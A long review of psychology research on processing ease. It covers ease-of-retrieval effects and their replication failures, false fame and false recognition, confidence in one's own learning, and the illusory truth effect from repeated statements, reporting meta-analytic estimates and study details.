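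The standard error shrinks as a study gets bigger, so β₀ estimates what a very large study would find. The estimate was a correlation of 0.10, or d of about 0.2. This method tends to correct too much when there is a real effect, so a common rule is to use the squared standard error in that case. Weingarten and Hutchinson preferred that version, which gave a correlation of 0.19, or d of about 0.4. For the more remote judgements, the corrected effect was indistinguishable from zero.

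They also asked how much of the effect ran through felt ease. In 143 cases they could calculate

total effect = a × b + c′

where a is the effect of list length on felt ease, b is the relation between felt ease and the judgement among people with equally long lists, and c′ is whatever effect remains. On average a × b was 0.11 and c′ was also about 0.11, so ease accounted for roughly half. The other half worked in the same direction as ease, so people can't have been going by the number of examples they had recalled, which would have pushed the other way. Contrary memories or inferences from the number requested might account for it.

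The even split is a rough estimate. A single rating of difficulty is a crude measure of ease, so some of the influence of ease will end up in c′. But confident people may both find every task easy and consider themselves assertive, which would inflate b even if ease had no influence. When Weingarten and Hutchinson adjusted for plausible amounts of both errors, the share due to ease fell.

The order of the questions made almost no difference, so there was little support for the worry that researchers create the effect by asking about difficulty before the judgement. The small size of the studies was a bigger problem. The typical comparison had 25 people in each group, but Weingarten and Hutchinson calculated that a reliable test needed about 58.

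### Two much larger samples

Yeager and colleagues (2019) tested seven well-known findings on representative samples of American adults in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*. They repeated the assertiveness study with 1,325 people and found no significant effect. In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, on the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack recalls a talk in which Jon Krosnick, one of the researchers, described twelve replications from the project, of which only this one failed.

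Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, mainly tested whether ease of recall affects how confident eyewitnesses are when they identify a suspect. They also repeated the assertiveness study with 661 people, following a preregistered plan. In three of their four studies, the longer lists felt harder, as intended, but the researchers found no evidence that this changed confidence or self-rated assertiveness.

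Both studies were large enough for their non-significant results to be evidence against an effect of d = 0.4 on assertiveness, rather than a sign that the samples were too small to detect one. For two groups of equal size, d is roughly 2 × √(F / N), where F is the test statistic and N the number of people. Schimmack gives F as 1.31 for the American study and 1.34 for the study by Groncki and colleagues, which correspond to d of about 0.06 and 0.09. Even if both differences were in the predicted direction, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would reach only to about 0.17 and 0.24, well below 0.4.

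Weingarten and Hutchinson had included large unpublished studies by Yeager and Krosnick, apparently from the same project. These barely affected the main average because the statistical model gave each paper some weight regardless of how many people took part. When they weighted the results by sample size alone, the average correlation for direct judgements was 0.14 with these studies and 0.24 without them. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether one very large study should count for more than dozens of small ones, as it should if the small ones are a biased selection.

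### The argument from selective publication

Schimmack argues that seven results from samples of fewer than ten people distorted Weingarten and Hutchinson's bias correction. Six came from one unpublished dissertation on children. It had 198 participants, but the analysis split them by age and topic into many tiny groups, most of which showed little effect. The regression treated these groups as small studies with small effects, which made the literature seem less biased than it was. When Schimmack weighted the results by sample size, the corrected effect fell to practically zero.

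He then ran his own meta-analysis of published studies, including some that appeared after 2014, using only the main test from each. The average effect was larger than Weingarten and Hutchinson's before correction, but again close to zero afterwards.

Schimmack also used a method called z-curve, which looks at how comfortably results clear the threshold for significance. If researchers are studying a strong effect with adequate samples, many results should clear it by a wide margin. Most of these only just cleared it. From their distribution, he estimated that about 8 per cent of all the tests researchers had run would have come out significant, whereas 83 per cent of the 128 in his analysis did. A rate of 8 per cent puts an upper limit on the proportion of significant results that could be false positives:

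(1 / 0.08 − 1) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.61

The successful repetitions of the assertiveness study are consistent with this. One of them, reported in *Applying Ease of Retrieval in Judgments* (Yahalom and Schul, 2016), found an implausibly large effect of d = 1.15 with 20 people. In 2011 Daniel Kahneman praised researchers for knowing how to reverse the effect as well as produce it. Schimmack thinks they only seemed to know, because failed attempts went unpublished. Theorists also disagreed about when the reversal should occur. Some early studies found that people with a personal stake in a topic relied less on ease, while Tormala and colleagues argued in 2002 that such people should rely on it more.

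A figure of exactly zero is open to doubt, because both meta-analyses extend a line beyond the data and small studies can find larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as students in a laboratory trying harder than people answering a survey at home. Schimmack's re-analysis also depends heavily on a few large samples, as he acknowledges, and the largest are Yeager and Krosnick's, so it is not fully independent of the failed replication. The z-curve result doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't use differences in sample size. The two big assertiveness studies deserve more weight here than either average, because they need no correction for missing results.

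When Schimmack tightened the significance threshold to p < .005, 36 results still passed, although he discounts five by Sanna and colleagues because Sanna has retracted eight articles. The more promising results include three experiments by Ofir and colleagues, in which people who recalled a few low-priced products thought a shop was cheaper than did people who recalled many. In three others, by Echterhoff and Hirst, people rated their memory of an event such as New Year's Eve as worse after trying to recall many facts about it.

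### Recent tests and what remains

More recent experiments have extended the method to new judgements, with similar results. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, showed 392 people unfamiliar brand logos alongside pleasant or unpleasant words, a procedure that makes people like or dislike the brands. Participants then recalled either one of the words or several before rating each brand. In the second of two experiments, recalling one word felt far easier than recalling six (d = 1.6), so the manipulation worked, but it made no difference to how much the words affected liking.

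The words did affect liking more among participants who said that recall was easy. But these participants may have paid more attention or remembered more, and in the second experiment the link was no longer significant once Ingendahl and colleagues took memory into account. They suggest that ease might not matter here because people knew that each brand had appeared with only a limited set of words, so trouble recalling six of them was little evidence of whether the brand was good.

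*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) reports two experiments, with 128 and 135 participants, on news headlines that were hard to classify as real or fake. Giving six reasons felt harder than giving two, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on how credible people found the headlines. This result is weaker evidence because even giving two reasons felt difficult, at nearly 7 on a nine-point scale.

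Asking people to recall few or many examples reliably changes how hard recall feels, but it probably changes how assertive they think they are only very slightly, if at all. Reliably detecting an effect of d = 0.1 would take about 1,600 people in each group. The experiment on childhood happiness, in which people recalled four or twelve events, used the same method and should be interpreted with the same caution. Tversky and Kahneman's broader claim is better supported, since people do misjudge frequencies when some examples are easier to recall than others. It remains unproven that the feeling of ease, rather than the examples themselves, causes the error.

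Ease of recall may still affect judgements when people have little other information, such as about prices in an unfamiliar shop, or when they are judging memory itself. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) found that people who had to recall twelve childhood events rated their childhood memory as poorer than did people who had to recall four. Difficulty in recalling the past is at least relevant to how good one's memory is. When judging their own assertiveness, however, most adults can draw on years of arguments, favours and complaints, so a few minutes of struggling to fill in a list adds very little information.

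## Ease, false familiarity and confidence in one's own learning

People judging their own memory have to rely partly on how remembering feels, which can mislead them. William James pointed out in 1890 that an image returning to the mind is only a copy, and becomes a memory when the person takes it to be from the past. Jacoby, Kelley and Dywan proposed in 1989 that people often infer this pastness from ease, treating it as a sign that they have met something before.

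People can mistake something new for something they have met before because it is easy to take in. This ease may also lead them to predict that they will remember it. Researchers measure actual memory separately, by how much people later recall or how accurately they tell old items from new ones.

### Ease and recollection

Tam (2006), in *Fluency-Based Production and Memorability-Based Reduction of False Alarms in Recognition Memory*, describes how Jacoby and Dallas began this line of research in 1981. They flashed words for 35 milliseconds and asked people to identify them. People identified more of the words they had studied beforehand, even if they had studied each for only a second, and the benefit remained 24 hours later. Jacoby and Dallas suggested that people can use the extra ease of identifying a word to decide whether they have studied it before.

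Their results also showed that recognition depends on more than ease. People recognised more words when they had thought about the words' meaning than when they had attended only to their appearance, but this made no difference to how well they identified the flashed words. A day's delay substantially reduced recognition but had very little effect on identification. To explain these differences, Jacoby and his colleagues distinguished familiarity, a feeling that comes from ease, from recollection, which is remembering the circumstances of the earlier encounter.

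A 1985 study by Johnston, Dark and Jacoby found another sign that ease alone doesn't determine whether people think they have seen a word before. On average, people read aloud the old words they failed to recognise faster than the new words they wrongly claimed to have seen. Reading speed is an imperfect measure of ease, but if ease alone decided the answers, people should have read those new words faster.

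### False fame

Since recollection fades faster than ease, there should be a period when a name still feels familiar but people can no longer say why. Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko tested this in 1989. People read a list of names aloud, supposedly as a pronunciation task. Either immediately or the next day, they judged whether each name on a second list belonged to a famous person. The second list mixed names from the first, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, with new non-famous names and the names of moderately famous people. The researchers told participants that nobody on the first list was famous, so anyone who remembered reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" there knew he wasn't famous.

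Bjork and Bjork (2003), in *Intentional Forgetting Can Increase, Not Decrease, Residual Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, give the results. These are the percentages of non-famous names that people wrongly called famous:

| | Names read earlier | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Tested immediately | 12% | 21% |
| Tested after 24 hours | 16% | 8% |

On the immediate test, people could usually recall where they had seen a name and rule it out as famous. A day later they mostly could not, and they judged the names they had read to be famous twice as often as new ones.

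People called the old names famous only slightly more often after a day, with the rate rising from 12 to 16 per cent. Most of the reversal comes from the new names, which people called famous much less often after a day. Different people took the two tests, and those in the delayed group may have been more cautious because they knew they remembered the list poorly. Comparing old and new names on the same day is therefore fairer.

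A day's delay changes many things besides recollection. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, produced the same pattern within one session by distracting people. In their second experiment, 40 students read 40 non-famous names. Half the students did so while listening for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. All the students then judged whether names were famous, again knowing that none of the names they had read was, and most took a recognition test afterwards.

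| | Full attention | Distracted while reading |
|---|---|---|
| New non-famous names called famous | 31% | 17% |
| Old non-famous names called famous | 19% | 27% |
| Old names recognised | 63% | 30% |

The researchers then estimated how familiar the names seemed to people who did not recognise them. A version of the reasoning that Jacoby set out as an equation in 1991 is

P = F × (1 − R)

where P is the proportion of old names called famous, R is the proportion recognised from the list, and F is the chance that someone calls an unrecognised name famous. With full attention F is 0.19 / 0.37, or about 0.51, and with distraction it is 0.27 / 0.70, or about 0.39. The same calculation for new names gives 0.31 and 0.19. Having read a name therefore raised its chance of seeming famous by 20 percentage points in both groups, although distraction had halved recognition.

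That exact match deserves some caution, because the equation assumes that how familiar a name feels is unrelated to whether the person recollects it, and the recognition rates come from a later test that only 30 of the students took. But the distracted students' greater tendency to call old names famous, 27 per cent against 17, does not depend on the equation.

Distraction during the fame test had a similar effect. In a third experiment, undistracted students called 13 per cent of old non-famous names famous and 18 per cent of new ones. Students who had to monitor spoken digits while judging the names called 28 per cent of the old ones famous and 14 per cent of the new ones. Checking where a name came from apparently takes attention. The researchers excluded 11 people, over a third of those tested with distraction, for doing badly on the listening task. These people's answers resembled those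 of the undistracted group, perhaps because they couldn't stop checking. When Jacoby tried the task himself, he couldn't stop trying to recognise the names.

Even telling people to forget names can produce false fame. Bjork and Bjork showed 48 students a list of non-famous names, then told half of them that it was the wrong list and to forget it. In a later fame test, these students called 52 per cent of the names on the list famous, compared with 36 per cent among students told to remember it. The two groups hardly differed on new non-famous names (21 and 19 per cent). The students told to forget called the listed names famous more often than new names that really were famous (42 per cent). Bjork and Bjork suggest that an instruction to disregard evidence in court could backfire in the same way, by making the source harder to recall while the information still feels familiar.

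Ease is unusually likely to influence people in the fame test. The famous names, such as Satchel Paige, were ones that 60 to 70 per cent of students could identify as famous, and Jacoby and colleagues told participants they wouldn't have to explain what anyone was famous for. Someone who had to name Sebastian Weisdorf's achievements would probably realise they knew of none. People also use more than familiarity to judge fame. When the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji adapted the procedure with delays of 24 or 48 hours, people needed less evidence to call a familiar male name famous than a familiar female one.

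### Making new words seem old

In the false-fame experiments, people had seen the names before. A stricter test of the inference from ease to familiarity is to make something easier to process without any earlier exposure, as in the 1990 experiment in which people thought they had seen the clearer words before. Jacoby and Whitehouse did this in 1989 by flashing a word for 16 milliseconds just before each word in a recognition test. People were more likely to say they had studied the test word when the flashed word was identical to it, whether or not they had studied it. When the first word stayed on the screen for 600 milliseconds, long enough to see clearly, an identical word made them less likely to say so, because they now had an obvious explanation for the ease.

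Ease of grasping a word's meaning can have the same effect. Whittlesea (1993), in *Illusions of Familiarity*, varied this ease by putting the test word in a context that led up to its meaning, and found that it could influence feelings about the past even more than ease of seeing did. In a later experiment of this type by Whittlesea and Williams, people studied single words and then judged whether they recognised words at the end of sentences. They wrongly recognised 21 per cent of new words that suited the sentence, such as "blessing" after "The old priest gave the nuns his ...", compared with 10 per cent of new words that didn't, such as "tunnel".

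Meaning also matters when no sentence leads up to the word. Fazendeiro, Winkielman and colleagues (2005), in *False recognition across meaning, language, and stimulus format*, had people study unrelated items such as "table" and "lock". People later falsely recognised items related to the studied ones, such as "key", more often than unrelated items such as "cup". This happened even when the studied and related words were in different languages, so visual similarity between the words can't explain it. The effect disappeared when people had reason to think that familiarity was uninformative.

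*On the Relationship Between Recognition Familiarity and Perceptual Fluency*, a review of behavioural and brain research, disputes the idea that familiarity comes from the ease of seeing or hearing something. It concludes that familiarity is affected more by meaning than by appearance and does not depend on brain areas specific to one sense. This is a serious objection to Jacoby and Dallas's original proposal, but it fits Whittlesea's finding that meaning was the stronger influence. Ease of seeing can still influence an uncertain judgement, as it did with the flashed words.

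These illusions seem to involve a vague sense of familiarity more than a detailed false memory. When Rajaram repeated the flashed-word experiment in 1993, she asked people whether they remembered studying each word or just knew they had. Flashing a word identical to the test word increased only the "know" answers. Other procedures can produce false memories that seem detailed. People who study "bed", "blanket" and "night" often claim to remember "sleep", which was not on the list, but they may have thought of it while reading, so ease may not be the cause.

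Relying on ease can also improve actual memory. *Attributions of Fluency*, by Mantonakis, Bernstein and Loftus, describes an experiment in which people saw pictures one, three or five times. When they were told to go by general familiarity because they would have no other cues, their recognition improved with repetition.

### Does ease have to be surprising?

Whittlesea and Williams, who ran the "phrawg" experiment, proposed that ease feels like familiarity only when it surprises people. They called this the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis. In another experiment in 1998, people studied a mixture of real words, easily pronounced nonwords such as "hension", and hard-to-pronounce nonwords such as "stofwus". In the recognition test, they read each item aloud, decided whether it was a word, and said whether they had studied it. In *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* (2001), Whittlesea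 and Williams added ratings of the same types of item.

| | Real words ("curtain") | Regular nonwords ("hension") | Irregular nonwords ("stofwus") |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items wrongly recognised | 16% | 37% | 9% |
| Judged easy to pronounce | 99% | 91% | 35% |
| Judged similar to English words | 84% | 57% | 14% |

As in the "phrawg" experiment, people read the real words fastest but did not falsely recognise them most often. Whittlesea and Williams argue that people expect "curtain" to be easy to read, so its ease doesn't surprise them. "Hension" reads so smoothly that people expect it to mean something, but they find no meaning. Because they are taking a memory test, they attribute the unexplained ease to having seen the item before.

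The account also explains why words at the end of a sentence seemed familiar only if there was a pause before them and the sentence left several possible endings, as "She cleaned the kitchen floor with a ..." does before "broom". The effect did not occur with "moss" after "The rolling stone gathers no ...", because everyone knows how that sentence ends. Whittlesea and Williams call the broom case "surprising coherence", meaning that people have a rough expectation and the word fulfils it unexpectedly well.

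Tam objects that the theory can become circular. No one can measure this surprise directly, so researchers may infer that a sentence was surprisingly coherent from the fact that it produced false recognition. Tam also tried to change the discrepancy in four experiments, for example by giving people false feedback about their reading speed or by altering whether the items had meanings. Discrepancy did not appear to cause false recognition.

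Tam proposes instead that people reject "curtain" because they think they would have remembered it, and have no such reason to reject "hension". In support, people were less likely to falsely recognise new items of a type that the experiment had made more memorable. Cleary, Morris and Langley (2007), in *Recognition Memory for Novel Stimuli*, suggest another possibility, that regular spelling increases false recognition only when the new items also resemble studied ones. They found that regular spelling generally helped people tell old items from new ones.

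Ease can cause false recognition however this dispute ends, because the experiments with flashed words and varying clarity produced the effect without nonwords. It is less certain that the ease has to be surprising. Both theories can explain "hension", but Tam's has the advantage that people can rate an item's memorability before anyone looks at their recognition errors.

### Large type and predicted memory

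In 2008 Rhodes and Castel asked people to study words in 18-point or 48-point type and predict how likely they were to recall each one, a prediction psychologists call a judgement of learning. People gave higher predictions for the larger words, but type size made little difference to how many they recalled. Larger type still raised predictions when Rhodes and Castel warned people that type size hardly affects memory. The effect disappeared when they made the large words harder to read, which suggested that ease was responsible.

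Undorf, Zimdahl and Bernstein report in *Perceptual fluency contributes to effects of stimulus size on judgments of learning* (2017) that several teams have replicated the finding that people expect to remember words better when they are in larger type. Chang and Brainerd's 2022 meta-analysis found that larger type does improve memory slightly, but by less than it raises predictions. People who expect to remember large words better are therefore probably exaggerating a small real difference.

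In 2014 Mueller, Dunlosky, Tauber and Rhodes challenged the explanation based on ease. People took no longer to identify 18-point words as words than 48-point ones, and no longer to study them. Most people also said they believed large words were easier to remember. In another test, the researchers told people only whether the next word would be large or small, and asked them to predict whether they would remember it before they saw it. The effect was about as big as usual. People couldn't have found the words easy to read before seeing them, so the belief was enough to produce the effect.

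Undorf and colleagues agree about type size but think the comparison was a poor test of ease. Adults with normal vision read at a fairly constant speed across a wide range of print sizes, which includes both 18-point and 48-point type at ordinary reading distances. So the team used pictures that began too small to recognise and grew in steps. In the first experiment, 29 students pressed a key when they could identify each object, then predicted whether they would recognise it later. Some objects grew twice as fast as others.

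Students identified the fast-growing objects after 9.4 seconds on average, and the slow ones after 16. They gave the fast ones slightly higher predictions, 63.7 per cent against 61.5. Actual recognition was the same for both, though it was so close to perfect that a small difference would have been hard to detect. The researchers split the effect on predictions into the part that ran through identification time and the rest:

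(−6.55 seconds × −0.88 points per second) − 3.54 points ≈ 2.2 points

The first part is positive because people identified objects 6.55 seconds sooner when the objects grew fast, and each second sooner went with a prediction 0.88 points higher. The remainder is negative, probably because of the design. An object that takes nine seconds to identify in a fast trial has grown much larger than one that takes nine seconds in a slow trial, so it is probably harder to make out.

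The estimate of 0.88 points may not reflect ease alone, because objects people identify early may also be more distinctive and so seem more memorable. But people gave higher predictions to objects they had identified while these were still small, which is the opposite of what they would have done if they had simply applied the belief that large things are memorable. In the fourth experiment, identification time was linked to predictions only among people who identified the objects themselves, and not among observers, who could rely only on beliefs. Ease therefore seems to affect predictions, but the overall difference between objects identified quickly and those identified slowly was only about two points on a 100-point scale.

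Besken and Mulligan found in 2014 that people expected to remember clearly spoken words better than words with pieces of the sound missing, but they remembered the fragmented words better. This doesn't show that harder material generally improves learning, and the results for hard-to-read fonts are mixed.

### The smooth lecturer

In 2013, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues studied this in a setting closer to a classroom. Students watched one of two videos, each about a minute long, in which the same instructor explained why calico cats are almost always female. In the smooth version she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other she slumped over her notes, looked away and spoke haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version predicted higher recall and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, but the two groups did not differ significantly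 in how much they recalled.

In a second experiment, the students could study a written script of the explanation after the video. Those who had seen the smooth version did not spend significantly less time on the script, so there was no clear sign that false confidence made them study less. The two groups again learned about the same amount.

The two videos differed in posture, eye contact and use of notes as well as in speech. Students may have predicted better recall because they found the explanation easier to follow, or because they believe that people learn more from a confident teacher. The lecture experiments can't separate these explanations, and Mueller and colleagues found the same difficulty with large type.

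Later studies have replicated the effect of fluent lecturing on students' confidence more consistently than its lack of effect on their learning. In 2018, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues again found greater confidence without better learning, but in 2020 Wilford and colleagues reported that a fluent lecturer can also improve students' performance. Students have little time to lose interest in a one-minute video, so a halting lecturer might do more harm over an hour.

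## Repeated statements and judged truth

Some people who read the name Sebastian Weisdorf in an experiment thought the next day that he was famous. Twelve years earlier, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had found a similar error with whole statements. They gave people 60 plausible but obscure statements, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and asked how sure they were that each was true or false. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give as examples "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because the capybara is a rodent.

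Participants rated a second list two weeks later and a third two weeks after that. Each list mixed new statements with some from the earlier sessions. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether or not they were true, while ratings of the new statements did not change. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, because seeing a statement again in the experiment gives participants no new evidence that it is true.

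Most later studies use a similar procedure. In an exposure phase, people read or hear statements, often while doing a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. Then, either immediately or up to several months later, they rate the truth of a list of statements, typically half repeated and half new.

Researchers can then calculate the effect in two ways:

between-item effect = (rating of old statements at test) − (rating of new statements at test)

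within-item effect = (rating of statements at test) − (rating of the same statements at exposure)

The between-item comparison is fair only if the old and new statements are equally plausible, so researchers usually make each statement old for some participants and new for others. The within-item comparison avoids this problem, but it can be affected by anything else that changes between sessions, such as how people use the scale. Hasher and colleagues could rule that out because ratings of the unrepeated statements stayed the same. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found a smaller effect within items (d = 0.39) than between items (d = 0.53). This may be because the within-item method requires people to rate truth at first exposure, which seems to weaken the effect.

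### How large the effect is

Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) planned to update that meta-analysis, but found that many older papers did not report enough information to calculate an effect size. They instead catalogued the research in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. Dechêne and colleagues had used values from other studies to fill in missing standard deviations for 23 of the 51 studies they combined.

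In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. They used only between-item comparisons but still had to estimate 136 missing standard deviations. They repeated the analysis with low and high values for these to see how much the estimates affected the results.

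The smaller studies tended to show larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak results went unpublished. In the earlier catalogue, 96 per cent of studies reported a significant effect. Ye and colleagues corrected for possible publication bias with the squared-standard-error method that Weingarten and Hutchinson preferred for ease of recall, and obtained an effect of g = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Other assumptions about the missing data gave estimates from 0.35 to 0.44. With an effect of 0.37, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60 per cent of the time.

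The correction is less accurate when the true effect varies a lot between studies, as it does here. Ye and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.071 within studies and 0.131 between them. This gives a standard deviation of

√(0.071 + 0.131) ≈ 0.45

which is larger than the average effect itself. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, repetition would fail to increase belief in about a fifth of the situations that researchers have studied. Some of this variation may come from differences in measurement, but much of it seems to depend on what people read and what they do while reading it.

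### What weakens it

These are the corrected averages for the three features that mattered most:

| | Effect (g) | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of statement** | | | |
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| **Task at first exposure** | | | |
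| Rating truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Only reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| **Cue at first exposure** | | | |
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Statement is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| Statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

Most of these comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between them may contribute to the results. For example, trivia experiments use statements that hardly anyone can judge from knowledge, whereas headline experiments often use real or fake news that people can partly assess. The smaller effect for headlines may therefore have little to do with the format. Even so, the average effect in trivia experiments is a poor guide to how much repetition increases belief in fake news.

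The effect of rating truth at first exposure has better support, because individual experiments have found it too. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), 527 people read 60 statements about invented brands, most of them labelled as either advertising or the result of a scientific study. About a minute after the last one, they rated the repeated statements as truer than 60 new ones. In a second experiment, participants judged the truth of each statement when they first saw it, and later rated the repeated statements no truer than the new ones.

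In Bell and colleagues' first experiment, repetition raised judged truth by about the same amount whether advertising made up 20 or 60 per cent of the statements. The researchers had expected that people who saw mostly advertising might stop treating repetition as a sign of truth. Participants also did not rate repeated advertising claims as significantly less true than other repeated claims. They could see the source when they first read each claim, but apparently made little use of it when judging the claim later.

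Someone who has to judge a statement immediately may think of reasons to doubt it, and may recall them at the test. People may also remember their first answer and try to be consistent. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit disappears after about two days. Hasher and colleagues held their sessions two weeks apart, which would explain why they found an effect even though their participants rated truth every time.

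Telling people that a particular statement is false can reverse the effect, so that repeated statements seem less true than new ones. The type of cue matters, though there is little evidence on each type. Corrections given after the exposure phase reduced the effect more than phrases such as "it is unlikely that ...". Labels had no reliable effect on average, but this average comes from only five results. Some of these labels were vague, and a plain "false" has worked better than "disputed by third-party fact-checkers".

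In the meta-analysis, general warnings that some statements may be false made no reliable difference to the effect of repetition on judged truth. The average effect was 0.34 with a warning before exposure and 0.44 without one. Yet an experiment by Jalbert and colleagues had found that such a warning substantially reduced the effect.

The meta-analysis is weak evidence against warnings. The difference of 0.10 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so it is compatible with warnings having no benefit or removing about half the effect. In 162 of the 366 cases, Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants had received a warning, and they excluded studies of interventions meant to reduce the effect. Jalbert and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it compared people who differed only in whether they received the warning. Warnings just before the test seem less promising, since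 the average effect was 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without one.

### A month later, or after 27 repetitions

Dechêne and colleagues found no sign that the effect fades. It averaged d = 0.48 both when the test came on the same day as exposure and when it came more than a week later. This is surprising if the effect depends on memory. But few of the studies tested more than one delay, so the comparison was mostly between experiments that also differed in other ways.

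Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested the same people after four delays. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before they collected the data. British adults sorted 64 obscure statements into topics such as geography and sport. They then rated 16 of these and 16 new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), and rated a different set of 16 old and 16 new statements a day, a week and a month later. The analysis included 567 people, of whom 507 completed all four tests.

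| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect was statistically significant every time, but after a month it was only about a fifth of its original size. This is stronger evidence about delay than either meta-analysis provides, because the people, the task and the type of statement stayed the same. Meta-analyses may also hide the decline by including studies in which people rated truth at first exposure. If those ratings mainly suppress the effect in the first two days, including these studies will lower the average for short delays but not for long ones.

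In the study, 85 per cent of participants gave repeated statements higher truth ratings, on average, than new ones. This finding is much firmer than the one on ease of recall, which nearly disappeared when researchers repeated the assertiveness experiment with hundreds of people.

Each further repetition seems to add less. Hassan and Barber showed people statements such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked them a week later how true the statements were. Ratings kept rising with the number of repetitions, roughly in line with

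rating = a + b × log(n + 1)

where n is the number of times a person saw the statement before the test. On a curve of this shape, the first showing adds about 19 times as much as the twenty-seventh. Repetition can also backfire if people notice a motive. When Koch and Zerback repeated a claim up to seven times within a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, readers tended to see the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief in the claim.

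### Ease, recognition or coherence

Most researchers think repeated statements seem truer because repetition makes them easier to process. In support of this, statements in clear print also tend to seem truer, and training can teach people to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

People might instead recognise the statement and reason that anything they have come across before is probably right. Some studies suggest that believing a statement is a repeat matters more than whether it is one. But the effect also occurs when people can't recall having seen the statement, so this deliberate reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

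If recognizing a statement reminds people that it feels easy to process because they read it in the experiment, recognition should weaken the effect of repetition on judged truth. The effect should then be smallest on an immediate test, when people best remember reading the statements. Another theory also predicts that the effect will grow with delay, because people gradually forget where they read a statement and come to think it had a more credible source. Henderson and colleagues found the opposite, with the largest effect on the immediate test.

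This seems to conflict with the false-fame experiments, in which people made more errors when they forgot the source. The results probably differ because remembering that a name was on the list showed that it wasn't famous, whereas remembering that a statement appeared in an experiment an hour ago doesn't show that it is false.

In 2017 Unkelbach and Rom proposed a different explanation, the referential theory. It holds that people judge a statement to be true when it corresponds to ideas in memory that fit together coherently. Most people already link "student" with "teacher", but probably not "capybara" with "marsupial". Reading the statement that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials creates that link, which is already in place when they read the statement again. Ease of processing is then partly a by-product of this coherence.

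The two explanations make different predictions about contradictions. Suppose someone who has read the capybara statement later reads "The capybara is the largest of the rodents". The words and most of the ideas are familiar, so the new statement should be easier to process than one about an unrelated topic. If people judge truth by ease alone, they should also find it more believable, whereas the referential theory predicts that they should find it less believable because it conflicts with the link they have already formed.

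Unkelbach and Rom tested this with 89 people. *Illusory implications* reports that participants responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to new statements, but judged them less true. If people judged truth by ease alone, they would have judged the contradictions more true. Garcia-Marques and colleagues also found that people rated contradictions as less true, though this result is reported only for an immediate test, not the one they gave a week later.

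The experiment doesn't rule out an influence of ease. Participants may have remembered the first statement, seen that it contradicted the second and disregarded the ease. Unkelbach and Rom also hadn't warned participants that some statements might be false, so participants may have believed what they read first.

Mikell and Powell tried to rule out that last possibility in *Illusory implications*, which reports three experiments with 1,020 people in total. They made it clear that statements could be false, then tested whether reading one affected belief in another that followed from it or conflicted with it. For example, "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986" conflicts with the fact that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003, but readers have to infer that Columbia had a crew who died to see the conflict. Reading the first statement in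 such pairs did affect how true people thought the second was. The two statements share few words, so the ease of processing familiar words is unlikely to explain this. Reading a claim can apparently also change what people believe, at least slightly.

The explanations are therefore partly compatible. Coherent links may make a statement easier to process, and people may rely on that ease when they can't remember anything more specific. The results on contradictions rule out only the simplest account, in which ease determines whether people judge a statement true, whatever it means.

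### Less frowning

Ease may also influence judgement by feeling slightly pleasant. In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in facial muscles. Seventy-five students sorted statements into topics. Ten minutes later they judged a mix of old and new statements as true or false, and after a week they did the same with different statements. Electrodes recorded activity in muscles that raise the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth, and in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together, which tends to tense with mental effort and unpleasant feelings.

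After ten minutes, repeated statements produced less frowning than new ones, but not more smiling. If anything, the smiling muscle was slightly less active. After a week, repetition made no detectable difference to any of the muscles.

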